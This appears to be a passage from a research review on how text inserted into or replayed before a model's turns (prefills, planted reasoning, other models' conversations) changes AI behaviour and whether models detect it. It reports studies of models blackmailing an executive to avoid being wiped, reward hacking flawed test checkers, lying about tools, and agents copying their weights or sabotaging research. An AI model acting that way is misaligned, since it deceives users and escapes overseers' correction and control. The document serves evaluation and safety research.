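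A further experiment on Opus is more informative because it varied the strength of the preference. The researchers brought back questions that Opus had answered less consistently across the seven paraphrases. Resistance to opposite-direction texts rose steeply with consistency, while detection stayed almost flat. Consistency roughly estimates the decision's probability, so this result is the benchmark's best evidence that decision surprisal predicts resistance.

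The pattern was the same on questions with higher stakes. On 331 items about ethics and statements such as a wish for more power, Opus's resistance to planted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or called the planted text its own mistake.

However, the two outcomes are not completely independent. The correlation of 0.08 is between averages, so it doesn't describe single trials. Opus's figures imply that it resisted about 68% of the planted reasoning texts it detected and 38% of those it didn't. Detection may not have caused the resistance, because the model was asked about authorship only after it had finished its reply. A model that has just contradicted its earlier text can treat the contradiction as a sign of tampering. Opus mentioned such a contradiction in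 half the cases where it disowned an earlier turn.

The interventions also don't perfectly separate resistance from detection. Imitating a Claude model's usual replies lowered its detection and, to a lesser extent, its resistance. Rephrasing lowered Gemini 3 Flash's resistance to planted starts by 21 percentage points. Warning Opus in advance that someone might have inserted text raised its resistance by 17 to 45 points and its detection by 24 to 28 points.

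### How surprisal fits in

Wang and colleagues did not measure log-probability, perplexity or surprisal in the paper or its appendices. Direction and voice are proxies for the two parts of the surprisal, but each has only two values, and the effect of changing either one is unknown in nats. If the pattern holds in nats, a filter based on total surprisal would mostly remove texts that the Claude models are likely to disown. It would be poor at predicting resistance, the behaviour the evaluator counts in this benchmark.

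G. and Lindsey took the opening of a chat model's own answer to a specific request, such as "Haggis is" from a request to describe haggis, and placed it after "Think of a food". The wording was still the model's own, so only the choice of topic was foreign. In all eight subject areas, the model's entropy over the following text was higher than when the same opening followed the specific request. In the base model the difference went the other way, which is evidence against the vaguer request alone causing the increase. An unexpected decision can therefore affect what follows even when the style is right, though higher entropy is not the same as different behaviour.

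They also asked Llama 3.1 70B to report whether someone had prefilled its answer. After the model had answered, they replaced its stored internal state for the user's request with the state from a request that matched the planted topic. In four of five subject areas, the probability of the answer "prefilled" fell from at least 56% to below 1%. Applying only the part of this change that lay along the model's internal representations of surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while applying only the rest reproduced the full effect. Llama's verdict seems to come from comparing the answer with what the request had led it to plan, not from how surprising the tokens were.

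This is some evidence that a surprisal score can't replace asking the model, at least for Llama. G. and Lindsey also cite Ackerman and Panickssery, who had found that perplexity poorly predicted a smaller Llama model's judgements about authorship. Whether either part of the surprisal predicts resistance is still untested. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 have open weights, and the benchmark's planted texts are public, so an evaluator could test this by computing each text's decision and style surprisal and comparing them with the model's final answers.

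## What happens when a model continues conversations another model wrote

The planted texts in the preference benchmark often argued for a choice the model would not have made. Replayed conversations are usually milder, because the earlier turns come from another chat model that was helping an ordinary user. Williams and colleagues ran such replays on a large scale at OpenAI, measuring how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved after its own earlier turns and after those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

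### How OpenAI checks its forecasts

For deployment simulation, the researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and call the conversation up to and including each message a prefix. The new model replies to each prefix, and GPT-5 grades only that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine include inventing tool results and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. After release, the same graders run on the new model's real traffic.

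The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each come from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and chats with attached files, so the results mainly describe ordinary consumer chat. They froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had improved the simulation after the model's launch, so the forecasts weren't purely pre-release.

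The table gives rates per 100,000 replies. The forecast is GPT-5.4's rate when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations. The error is the ratio between the forecast and the real GPT-5.4 rate, with the larger divided by the smaller.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error (times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
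| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
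| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Misrepresents completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
| Claims background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| States that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
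| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |

The median error is about 1.5, which is also the median that OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports across all its forecasts. The five largest errors are all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

Part of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because many rates barely changed between the two models. Reusing GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast worked about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8. Across three model launches, it also predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes in disallowed content, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of deliberately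 difficult prompts.

The row on lying about tools is the most informative about the effect of foreign text. GPT-5.2 lied about tools 65 times per 100,000 replies. When GPT-5.4 took over GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate tripled to 198, close to the 207 GPT-5.4 later showed in real use. GPT-5.4 therefore lied at nearly the same rate as in real use, even though GPT-5.2 had written all the earlier turns.

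If the older turns pulled GPT-5.4 towards GPT-5.2's habits, the forecasts should tend to fall between the two models' real rates. Ten of the 20 forecasts do, including those for hate, extremism and needless requests for confirmation. This is consistent with a mild pull, but faults in the simulated environment could produce the same pattern.

### Separating the prefixes from the environment

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue GPT-5.4's own conversations in the same simulated environment. The forecast's error then splits into two factors:

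forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes ÷ rate on its own prefixes) × (rate on its own prefixes ÷ real rate)

The first factor is the forced rate divided by the natural rate. Both are measured inside the simulation with the same model and software, so only the source of the conversations changes. In the second factor, GPT-5.4 wrote the earlier turns on both sides of the comparison, so this factor mostly reflects differences between the simulation and the live product, such as tools that respond differently.

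The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, this puts the rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes between about 0.7 and 4.3 per 100,000, while the real rate was 35.2, so the environment alone put the estimate off by a factor of at least eight. The researchers' main suspected cause is that they sampled replies through different software from the live product, a difference they have since corrected.

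The two factors can also cancel out. The forecast for violent wrongdoing matched the real rate exactly, but it would also have matched if the foreign prefixes had doubled the rate and the environment had halved it. An evaluator who checks only the final forecast can't rule this out, so the run on the model's own prefixes is worth the effort.

The figure of 2.5 includes more than the effect of who wrote the turns. GPT-5.2's conversations date from December and January and GPT-5.4's from two weeks in March, so the users and their requests differ too. OpenAI calls this part of the error "prompt distribution shift". Misbehaviour rates typically varied more over the course of one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. Chance also contributes. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations,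 the forecast for extremism rests on two or three replies. The largest of 20 noisy ratios tends to overstate the largest true ratio, so the effect of authorship on these overall rates may well be smaller than 2.5 times.

The effect on an individual conversation could still be larger. Some of the sampled messages open a conversation, so their prefixes contain no model text. If half the prefixes were like this and foreign turns tripled the rate in the other half, the overall rate would only double. Increases in some conversations can also offset decreases in others. GPT-5.2 is also closely related to GPT-5.4, so its turns were probably only mildly off-policy.

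### Whether a replay looks like a test

A replay could change behaviour by making the model suspect an evaluation. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.2 continue conversations in which it had written the earlier assistant turns. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read whole conversations and classified 5.12% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional test suites. Reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored was also rare, at 0.076% in simulation and 0.12% in real traffic. These figures show that the replay procedure is realistic, but they don't measure whether GPT-5.2 would notice turns written by another model.

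For agents, a realistic replay also needs realistic tool responses. The researchers took about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees, had GPT-5.5 continue GPT-5.4's work, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. A judge model then saw a real ending and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. With a basic tool simulator, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access.

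OpenAI still uses the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Environment errors distort a comparison like this less than they distort a forecast of an absolute rate, because errors that affect both models equally cancel out.

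### Older users and much older models

Outside evaluators, who can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers shared these chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replaced the last reply in 100,000 of the conversations with new ones from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for estimates from recent OpenAI traffic. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

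WildChat changes both the users and the model that answered them. GPT-3.5's turns are presumably much more off-policy for GPT-5.4 than GPT-5.2's are. WildChat's users also agreed to publish their conversations, and they wrote two or three years earlier, with different expectations of what a chatbot can do. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, so the modest rise in error doesn't show that foreign text hardly matters.

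The conversations are also short. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), about 67% of the sample had two user messages or fewer. The new model rewrites the final reply, so these prefixes contain at most one reply by the older model, and those with a single user message contain none. Results could be quite different for longer conversations.

Even so, the new models still showed their own behaviors. GPT-5.1 was the first of these models to show calculator hacking, and it did so on WildChat at a rate similar to its real one, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the earlier turns. Predictions were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors there at about 37 times those in the other categories, though a few very large errors may account for most of that figure. WildChat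 contains few requests for such work, which is the most likely cause of the worse predictions.

An evaluator who replays a closely related model's ordinary chats can expect that model's turns to change most overall misbehaviour rates much less than the environment can. This doesn't extend to long agent runs, or to texts written to push the model towards something it would not otherwise do.

### When the earlier turns do change the result

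The wording of a conversation's history can, by itself, change how a model continues it. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) tested models playing characters in conversations with users. It compared two versions of the history that had the same user messages, events and promises, one written in a specific, natural style and the other in a generic, repetitive style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the well-written history and below it after the poorly written one.

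The history shown to the judge might alone have affected its scores. To check, the researchers kept the replies fixed and swapped the histories. The difference between the replies accounted for 0.49 points of the judge's score, and the visible history for −0.16, so the replies had changed. This experiment graded writing quality, which a model can easily copy from earlier turns. A decision such as whether to lie about a tool may depend less on style.

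Turns from another source can also hide a model's failure if they are better than its own. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a model played a controller over 36 turns, with a history containing either its own earlier answers or what the real controllers had said. With simple instructions, the results were almost the same. With an overloaded set of instructions, the model's answers deteriorated within ten turns when the history contained its own answers, but stayed steady when it contained the real controllers' answers. In one case, the model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff, which it made correctly once the researchers restored the real history.

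The real history caused a separate error under every set of instructions. The controllers had volunteered wind and pressure readings, so the model did too, but with invented values. An evaluator who replaces only the last reply in a transcript would miss the first problem, in which the model's mistakes compound, because the model never continues from its own earlier replies. In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but those tests used ChatGPT traffic, where mistakes may compound less often.

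Evidence also suggests that chat models process their own text differently from other models' text. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of models' predictions on conversations written by several models. Each chat model had lower entropy on its own writing than on the others', and lower still when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. A base model showed almost no difference between its own writing and other models'. Authorship can therefore affect a model's predictions even when the rate of a particular misbehaviour stays the same.

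### Whether models recognise ordinary foreign turns

Wang and colleagues asked models whether they had written the earlier turns in 17,835 harmless transcripts, which six models had produced. Some transcripts were attempts to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Others were everyday chats and office-style agent tasks, in which an auditor model played the user. Unlike the misaligned transcripts in other tests, this collection includes text that the tested model had written.

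The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%, under four wordings of the question.

| Model and transcripts | Asks if text was inserted | Doesn't mention insertion | Invites reasoning | Describes prefill attacks in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 80.0% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 54.3% | 52.7% | 78.0% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.2, coding | 41.0% | 42.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
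| Claude Opus 4.5, chat | 52.3% | 55.2% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chat | 49.8% | 49.3% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2, chat | 74.0% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 72.9% |

No model did well in every setting, and rewording could change a score by about 30 percentage points. The Claude models did best on coding and GPT-5.2 on chat. If these models had a general ability to recognise their own text, their scores should not depend so heavily on the setting. They seem instead to use whatever clues a transcript contains, including the hidden tags that Inspect added to GPT-5.2's messages.

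Success was another misleading clue. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had solved the problem. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and passed the tests. It claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned most successful runs, both its own and other models'. An agent's answer about whether it wrote a failed run may therefore reflect how it responds to failure more than how off-policy the run is.

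### A controlled test with one replaced turn

Differences in task and success make the transcripts hard to compare, so Wang and colleagues built a second test in which every model saw the same text. They took 198 conversations from two public datasets and made 14 versions of each, for a total of 2,772 items. The target assistant turn was unchanged in two versions, and in most of the others one of six models had written a replacement. Fourteen tested models rated from 0 to 100 how likely the target turn was to have come from a different source than the other assistant turns.

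AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such ratings separate replaced turns from original ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two replaced turns were rated 80 and 40 and two originals 50 and 20, the replaced turn would have the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75.

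Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.59. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, which means it usually found the original turns more suspicious. These figures exclude the easiest items, where the replacement came from an unrelated conversation.

The test measures something narrower than self-recognition, because a model could do well by detecting that one turn didn't match its neighbours. In one item, a formal reply with a bulleted list of crime-statistics websites sits among short, casual remarks. The "original" turns came from the datasets rather than the model under test, so they were off-policy too. The results support this reading, because the six sources were about equally easy for each tested model to detect. Some of those sources, such as Claude Sonnet 4, were also tested models, and apparently their own writing wasn't much more familiar to them than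 the other sources' writing.

Models rarely mentioned tampering unless asked about it. When they simply continued the conversations, they mentioned it in fewer than 1% of replies, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so at all. In one item, a paragraph about a software tool replaced a turn in the middle of a conversation about a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100, but when told to continue, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the odd turn.

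The replacements also had little effect on the general type of reply. Judges sorted 38,808 continuations by whether the model carried on, asked for clarification, made a correction or refused. On average, the share that carried on was 2.8 percentage points higher after a replaced turn than after an original one. These categories are too broad to detect a change in what the model advised. The comparison also doesn't show how often the model carries on after its own turns, because it wrote neither the original turns nor the replacements.

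### The missing comparison with likelihood

As with the preference benchmark, nobody graded the earlier turns in these replays and attribution tests by their probability under the tested model. The results average over likely and unlikely turns, so they don't show whether a likelihood score could identify the few prefixes after which the behaviour changes a lot.

An evaluator could use WildChat and an open-weight model to test whether surprisal predicts how much another model's turns change behaviour. For each conversation, the evaluator would compute the surprisal of the older model's turns under the tested model, have the tested model write replacements for them, and compare its final replies after the two histories. If surprisal is a good predictor, the behaviour should differ more in conversations where it was high for the length and topic. The evaluator would have to exclude some conversations,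 because the user's next message may respond to something missing from the replacement.

Rare behaviours would need a very large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a behaviour is 1.5 times as common after unlikely turns as after likely ones, an evaluator needs about 80 cases in the group with the lower rate, and a similar number of conversations in the other group. At GPT-5.4's real rate for concealing uncertainty, that means about 32,000 conversations per group. At its rate for extremism, it means about 1.7 million per group, which is more than the whole of WildChat.

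## What happens when reasoning or actions are inserted into a model's turn

In OpenAI's replays, the older model's turns were ordinary chat replies, and the new model started a fresh turn after them. A sentence inserted into a model's reasoning arrives in the middle of a decision. It could change the outcome far more than an old chat reply does, or fit so badly that it has no effect. *Thought Branches* compares sentences the model wrote at the point of insertion with sentences from elsewhere.

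### Sentences inserted into reasoning about blackmail

In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a consulting firm's email. It learns that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m., and that Johnson is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. A second scenario tests whistleblowing.

Macar and colleagues used four open reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For their blackmail experiment, they collected 20 reasoning traces per model that ended in blackmail. In each trace, they picked the five sentence positions that most influenced the outcome and inserted one short sentence that might deter the model. This sentence contained a doubt, an ethical concern, a mention of consequences, an alternative, a call for a pause or a question about the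 approach.

Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy comparison, the researchers had the model write many possible next sentences at that point and used sentence embeddings to keep those close to the intended meaning. They call these sentences resampled.

Sentences from the three off-policy sources mostly had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, in a more consistent direction, and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar when the researchers chose positions at random.

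Each insertion was also classified by its immediate effect, judged from the 128 characters before it and the 128 after. The model either carried on as before, acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan, or changed its plan.

| Scenario and immediate effect | Handwritten | Another model | Same model, other run | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
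| Blackmail: acknowledged | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan shift | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: plan shift | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored about a quarter of the off-policy sentences but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. Most of that difference came from models acknowledging resampled sentences more often, while plan shifts were only 3 to 5 percentage points more common. That increase seems too small to explain the large difference in outcomes. The mismatch may arise partly because a plan shift can go in any direction. In one example, a handwritten question about whether this was the right approach led the model to turn from a technical obstacle to exploiting Johnson's affair.

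By the same-tokens argument, authorship alone can't cause this difference, so it must come from the sentences themselves. Wording foreign to the model can't fully explain it, because sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than sentences from other models. Both kinds lacked a connection to the reasoning just before them. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" referred to an idea the model had just raised about getting Johnson's passcode, while "But I'm not sure," taken from another run, wasn't tied to any particular idea.

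This also limits what the experiment shows about likelihood. Doubting a particular idea is a different decision from expressing general doubt, so the resampled sentences differed in meaning as well as probability. Resampling also works only at positions where the model sometimes writes a suitable sentence. If the researchers dropped the remaining positions from the resampled group alone, that group would contain more positions where the model was already wavering, which would exaggerate its effects.

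An on-policy sentence doesn't always have an effect. When Macar and colleagues inserted statements about self-preservation, such as a wish to survive, the blackmail rate barely changed, whether or not the statements were resampled. So when a planted sentence changes nothing, an evaluator can't conclude that it failed because it was off-policy. The idea it expresses may have no influence on the behaviour.

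### Choosing sentences by their log-probability

In an appendix, Macar and colleagues describe an AI agent that wrote its own sentences to insert and could look up their log-probabilities under the tested model. Its sentences still reduced blackmail less than the resampled ones did. The researchers take this as a sign that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw token probability.

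An agent that looks for probable sentences may choose safe, generic ones, like the writer who always chose "all", while the model's own doubts would include many specific ones, each less probable. But the appendix compares only the effects on blackmail and gives no surprisals for the inserted sentences. The agent may also have failed to find sentences as likely as the resampled ones.

### Ignoring, correcting or following the text

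In a 2026 talk, Macar and colleagues said that off-policy sentences have little effect because the mismatch triggers error correction. The model ignores or overwrites the earlier step, treating it as "not me" or "not relevant". "Not relevant" fits the same-model sentences better, since they were in the model's own style.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives separate evidence that models can treat a planted word as not their own. Researchers put an unlikely word into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. By default, the model called the word an accident. When the researchers added an internal representation of the word to the model's activations on the preceding text, the model accepted the word as intended. Adding the representation only after the word did not have a similar effect. The model seems to compare what appears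 in its reply with what it was about to write. However, the experiment measured what the model said about the word, not whether the word influenced later decisions.

A model can reach the same final answer by ignoring an inserted text or by correcting it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answer correctly after researchers insert an error into their reasoning. To distinguish the two explanations, one version of the experiment hides the question. The model then has only the corrupted reasoning to work from, so it cannot ignore that reasoning and solve the problem again from the question.

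Whether the model gets a chance to reconsider also matters. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a small grid to collect a key and reach a goal. They stopped its reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence claiming that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second-choice move was correct. They then forced an immediate answer and recorded the probability the model gave each of the four moves.

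Here a handwritten sentence had a very large effect. The analysis covers the 201 cases in which the planted move differed from the model's eventual move. The table groups them by the probability the model gave its eventual move just before the insertion. The planted move can have at most the remaining probability, and never more than 50% because it is the second choice, which sets a minimum for its decision surprisal.

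| Probability of the eventual move | Minimum surprisal of the planted move (nats) | Switched to the planted move |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 0.7 | 100% |
| 70–85% | 1.2 at 70%, 1.9 at 85% | 92.5% |
| 85–95% | 1.9 at 85%, 3.0 at 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 3.0 | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the top choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect came mostly from the claim about the correct move. The results may differ from the blackmail results because GPT-OSS-20B had to answer immediately and could not recheck the grid and find that the claim was wrong. But the tasks and sentences also differ greatly, so testing this explanation would require inserting the same sentence before both an immediate answer and further reasoning.

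Longer passages can influence a model's answer even when they come from a different context. Okcu and colleagues paired the prompt from one grid position with part of the reasoning from another, where the model had made a different move. Across 396 such pairs, when forced to answer, the model assigned an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the borrowed reasoning and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made from the prompt's position.

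Macar and colleagues found a more gradual version of this in multiple-choice questions. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 a hint towards a wrong answer and collected 40 reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. Then they removed the hint, kept the opening sentences of each trace, and let the model finish 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Usually no single sentence accounted for the change. The hinted reasoning was slightly biased at many steps, but apparently not in ways that made the model backtrack immediately.

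### When foreign text makes correction less likely

A model can also be less likely to correct errors when another model wrote the beginning of its response. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models start solving maths problems. They stopped each solution after 100 tokens and had Llama 3.1 405B introduce an error, such as a misplaced decimal point. The original model then finished the solution. For comparison, every model also finished the same set of beginnings, written by another model, with errors introduced in the same way.

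QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model, solved 95.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, without interference. It solved 66.4% when continuing from its own beginning with an error in it, and only 24.0% when continuing from the other model's beginning with an error in it. Silver and colleagues found that whether QwQ checked its work depended on the style of the text it was continuing, and the other model's plainer style apparently kept it from starting to check. An evaluator who used only the common beginnings would have greatly underestimated how well QwQ corrects its own work.

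Other models showed little or no such effect. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.3% after its own beginnings and 87.0% after the foreign ones. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better after the foreign ones, at 46.4% compared with 43.1%. So the gap can have either sign, and its size varies greatly between models given the same foreign text.

In both conditions, Llama 3.1 405B wrote the planted error, not the tested model. Silver and colleagues warn that such errors are probably very off-policy and may be unusually easy to notice. They suggest choosing errors that the tested model itself considers probable, but they could not do this because the commercial interfaces they used did not return token probabilities.

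The results on inserted sentences are also more mixed for maths problems. When Macar and colleagues repeated their experiment on these, models ignored 32.3% of the resampled sentences, more than from any other source, and only 9.2% of the handwritten ones. Resampled sentences still had the highest average local-effect score, 3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. A handwritten prompt to check a calculation makes sense almost anywhere in a solution, which may be why it depends less on a close fit with the preceding text.

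A very surprising insertion could also make the model's continuation more varied, regardless of the insertion's content. G. and Lindsey found an internal signal in chat models that tracks how surprising the latest token was, and manipulating this signal changed the entropy of the model's next predictions. More varied continuations might lower the rate of a behaviour that was almost certain and raise the rate of one that was almost absent, though their experiments did not measure such rates.

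### Three sources of planted reasoning

In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published log-probabilities and behaviour rates for the same planted texts. It was looking for early signs of reward hacking, in which a model passes an automatic check without doing the task. Its coding problems came with flawed checkers and hints about the flaws. For example, one checker skipped every test if the code contained a certain comment.

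EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS-20B on other kinds of exploit and saved copies of the model during training. For each copy, the researchers started the model's reasoning with the first few words of reasoning that led towards an exploit, then let the model write the rest of its reasoning and its solution. The inserted reasoning came from three sources.

The first source of reasoning was a "related donor", another copy of GPT-OSS-20B trained to write exploits without reasoning first. When it was allowed to reason, its reasoning tended to lead towards exploits but still resembled the original model's, because the training had not targeted the reasoning directly. The second source was an "unrelated donor", a trained Qwen 3 8B. The third was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was asked to write plausible reasoning that would lead to the exploit.

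The table gives EleutherAI's results after a single training step. The surprisal per word is the negative log-probability divided by the number of words.

| Source | Measure | 5 words | 10 words | 45 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related donor | Log-probability | −15.8 | −30.9 | −86.9 | −145.9 |
| | Surprisal per word (nats) | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| | Exploit rate | 4.1% | 4.1% | 13.1% | 18.6% |
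| Unrelated donor | Log-probability | −44.5 | −60.4 | −147.8 | −264.9 |
| | Surprisal per word (nats) | 8.9 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| | Exploit rate | 3.8% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Log-probability | −28.8 | −39.0 | −127.3 | −327.9 |
| | Surprisal per word (nats) | 5.8 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| | Exploit rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Likelihood alone doesn't put the three sources in order of their effect. At every length, the related donor's text was the most probable and led to the most exploits. But at five words, the unrelated donor's text was less probable than Claude's (−44.5 versus −28.8) and still led to exploits more often (3.8% versus 0.5% of the time). The same reversal occurs at 10 and 45 words.

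The way EleutherAI cut the Qwen text probably explains much of this. Qwen often reasoned for a long time before mentioning an exploit, so EleutherAI started each planted passage where the exploit first came up. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning therefore opened with the idea of an exploit. Such an abrupt start is improbable and also steers the model effectively. Some of the surprisal presumably came from the decision the evaluator wanted to plant, while Claude's opening words may have conveyed less of that decision.

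The values per word are comparable only within a column. Surprisal per word falls by more than half between the related donor's 5-word and 100-word texts, but this doesn't mean the later words were a better imitation. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that the first token of a reasoning step is consistently less probable than the rest, because the reasoning can go in many directions there. In a longer step, that token has less weight in the average.

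More planted text strengthened the effect only when it came from the related donor, where the exploit rate rose from 4.1% to 18.6%. A hundred words from Claude had hardly more effect than five. Claude's text also became less natural as it went on. If the longer passages extend the shorter ones, its last 55 words averaged 3.6 nats each, compared with 1.1 for the related donor's. This is compatible with the idea that a model follows a long passage if it resembles the model's own reasoning and abandons it otherwise. However, the related donor's passages came from attempts in which it had exploited the checker, so they may also have contained better plans or covered easier problems.

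A strong effect from planted text also doesn't show that the model would often behave that way on its own. Without planted text, the same copy of GPT-OSS-20B exploited the checker in about 0.03% of attempts, an estimate based on only two successes. The related donor's 100-word passages raised that rate about 640-fold. This donor was the most natural of the three sources, yet it produced by far the largest gap between forced and natural rates. These findings are compatible because the researchers chose the passages to put the model into a rare state.

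In a slightly later copy of the model, 62.5% of 56 natural exploits followed reasoning with no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". These exploits looked more like accidents than plans, so planting a plan to exploit the checker, however natural its wording, would not show how often they happen. EleutherAI also used the log-probabilities for a separate problem, estimating natural exploit rates from the planted runs.

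### Continuing misaligned actions

For serious misconduct, evaluators seldom have natural runs to compare with. Wang and colleagues' misalignment-continuation test, for example, used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent copied its own weights to another computer, sabotaged research or accessed data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts and revised them until they passed Claude Sonnet 4's check for realism.

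Each transcript had labels marking the messages that contained evidence of misconduct. The researchers picked a random labeled message from the last quarter of the transcript, cut the transcript just before it, and had the tested model write the next message. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the new message continued the misconduct and whether it admitted that the earlier actions were wrong.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%. Models openly admitted the misconduct less often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in fewer than 10%.

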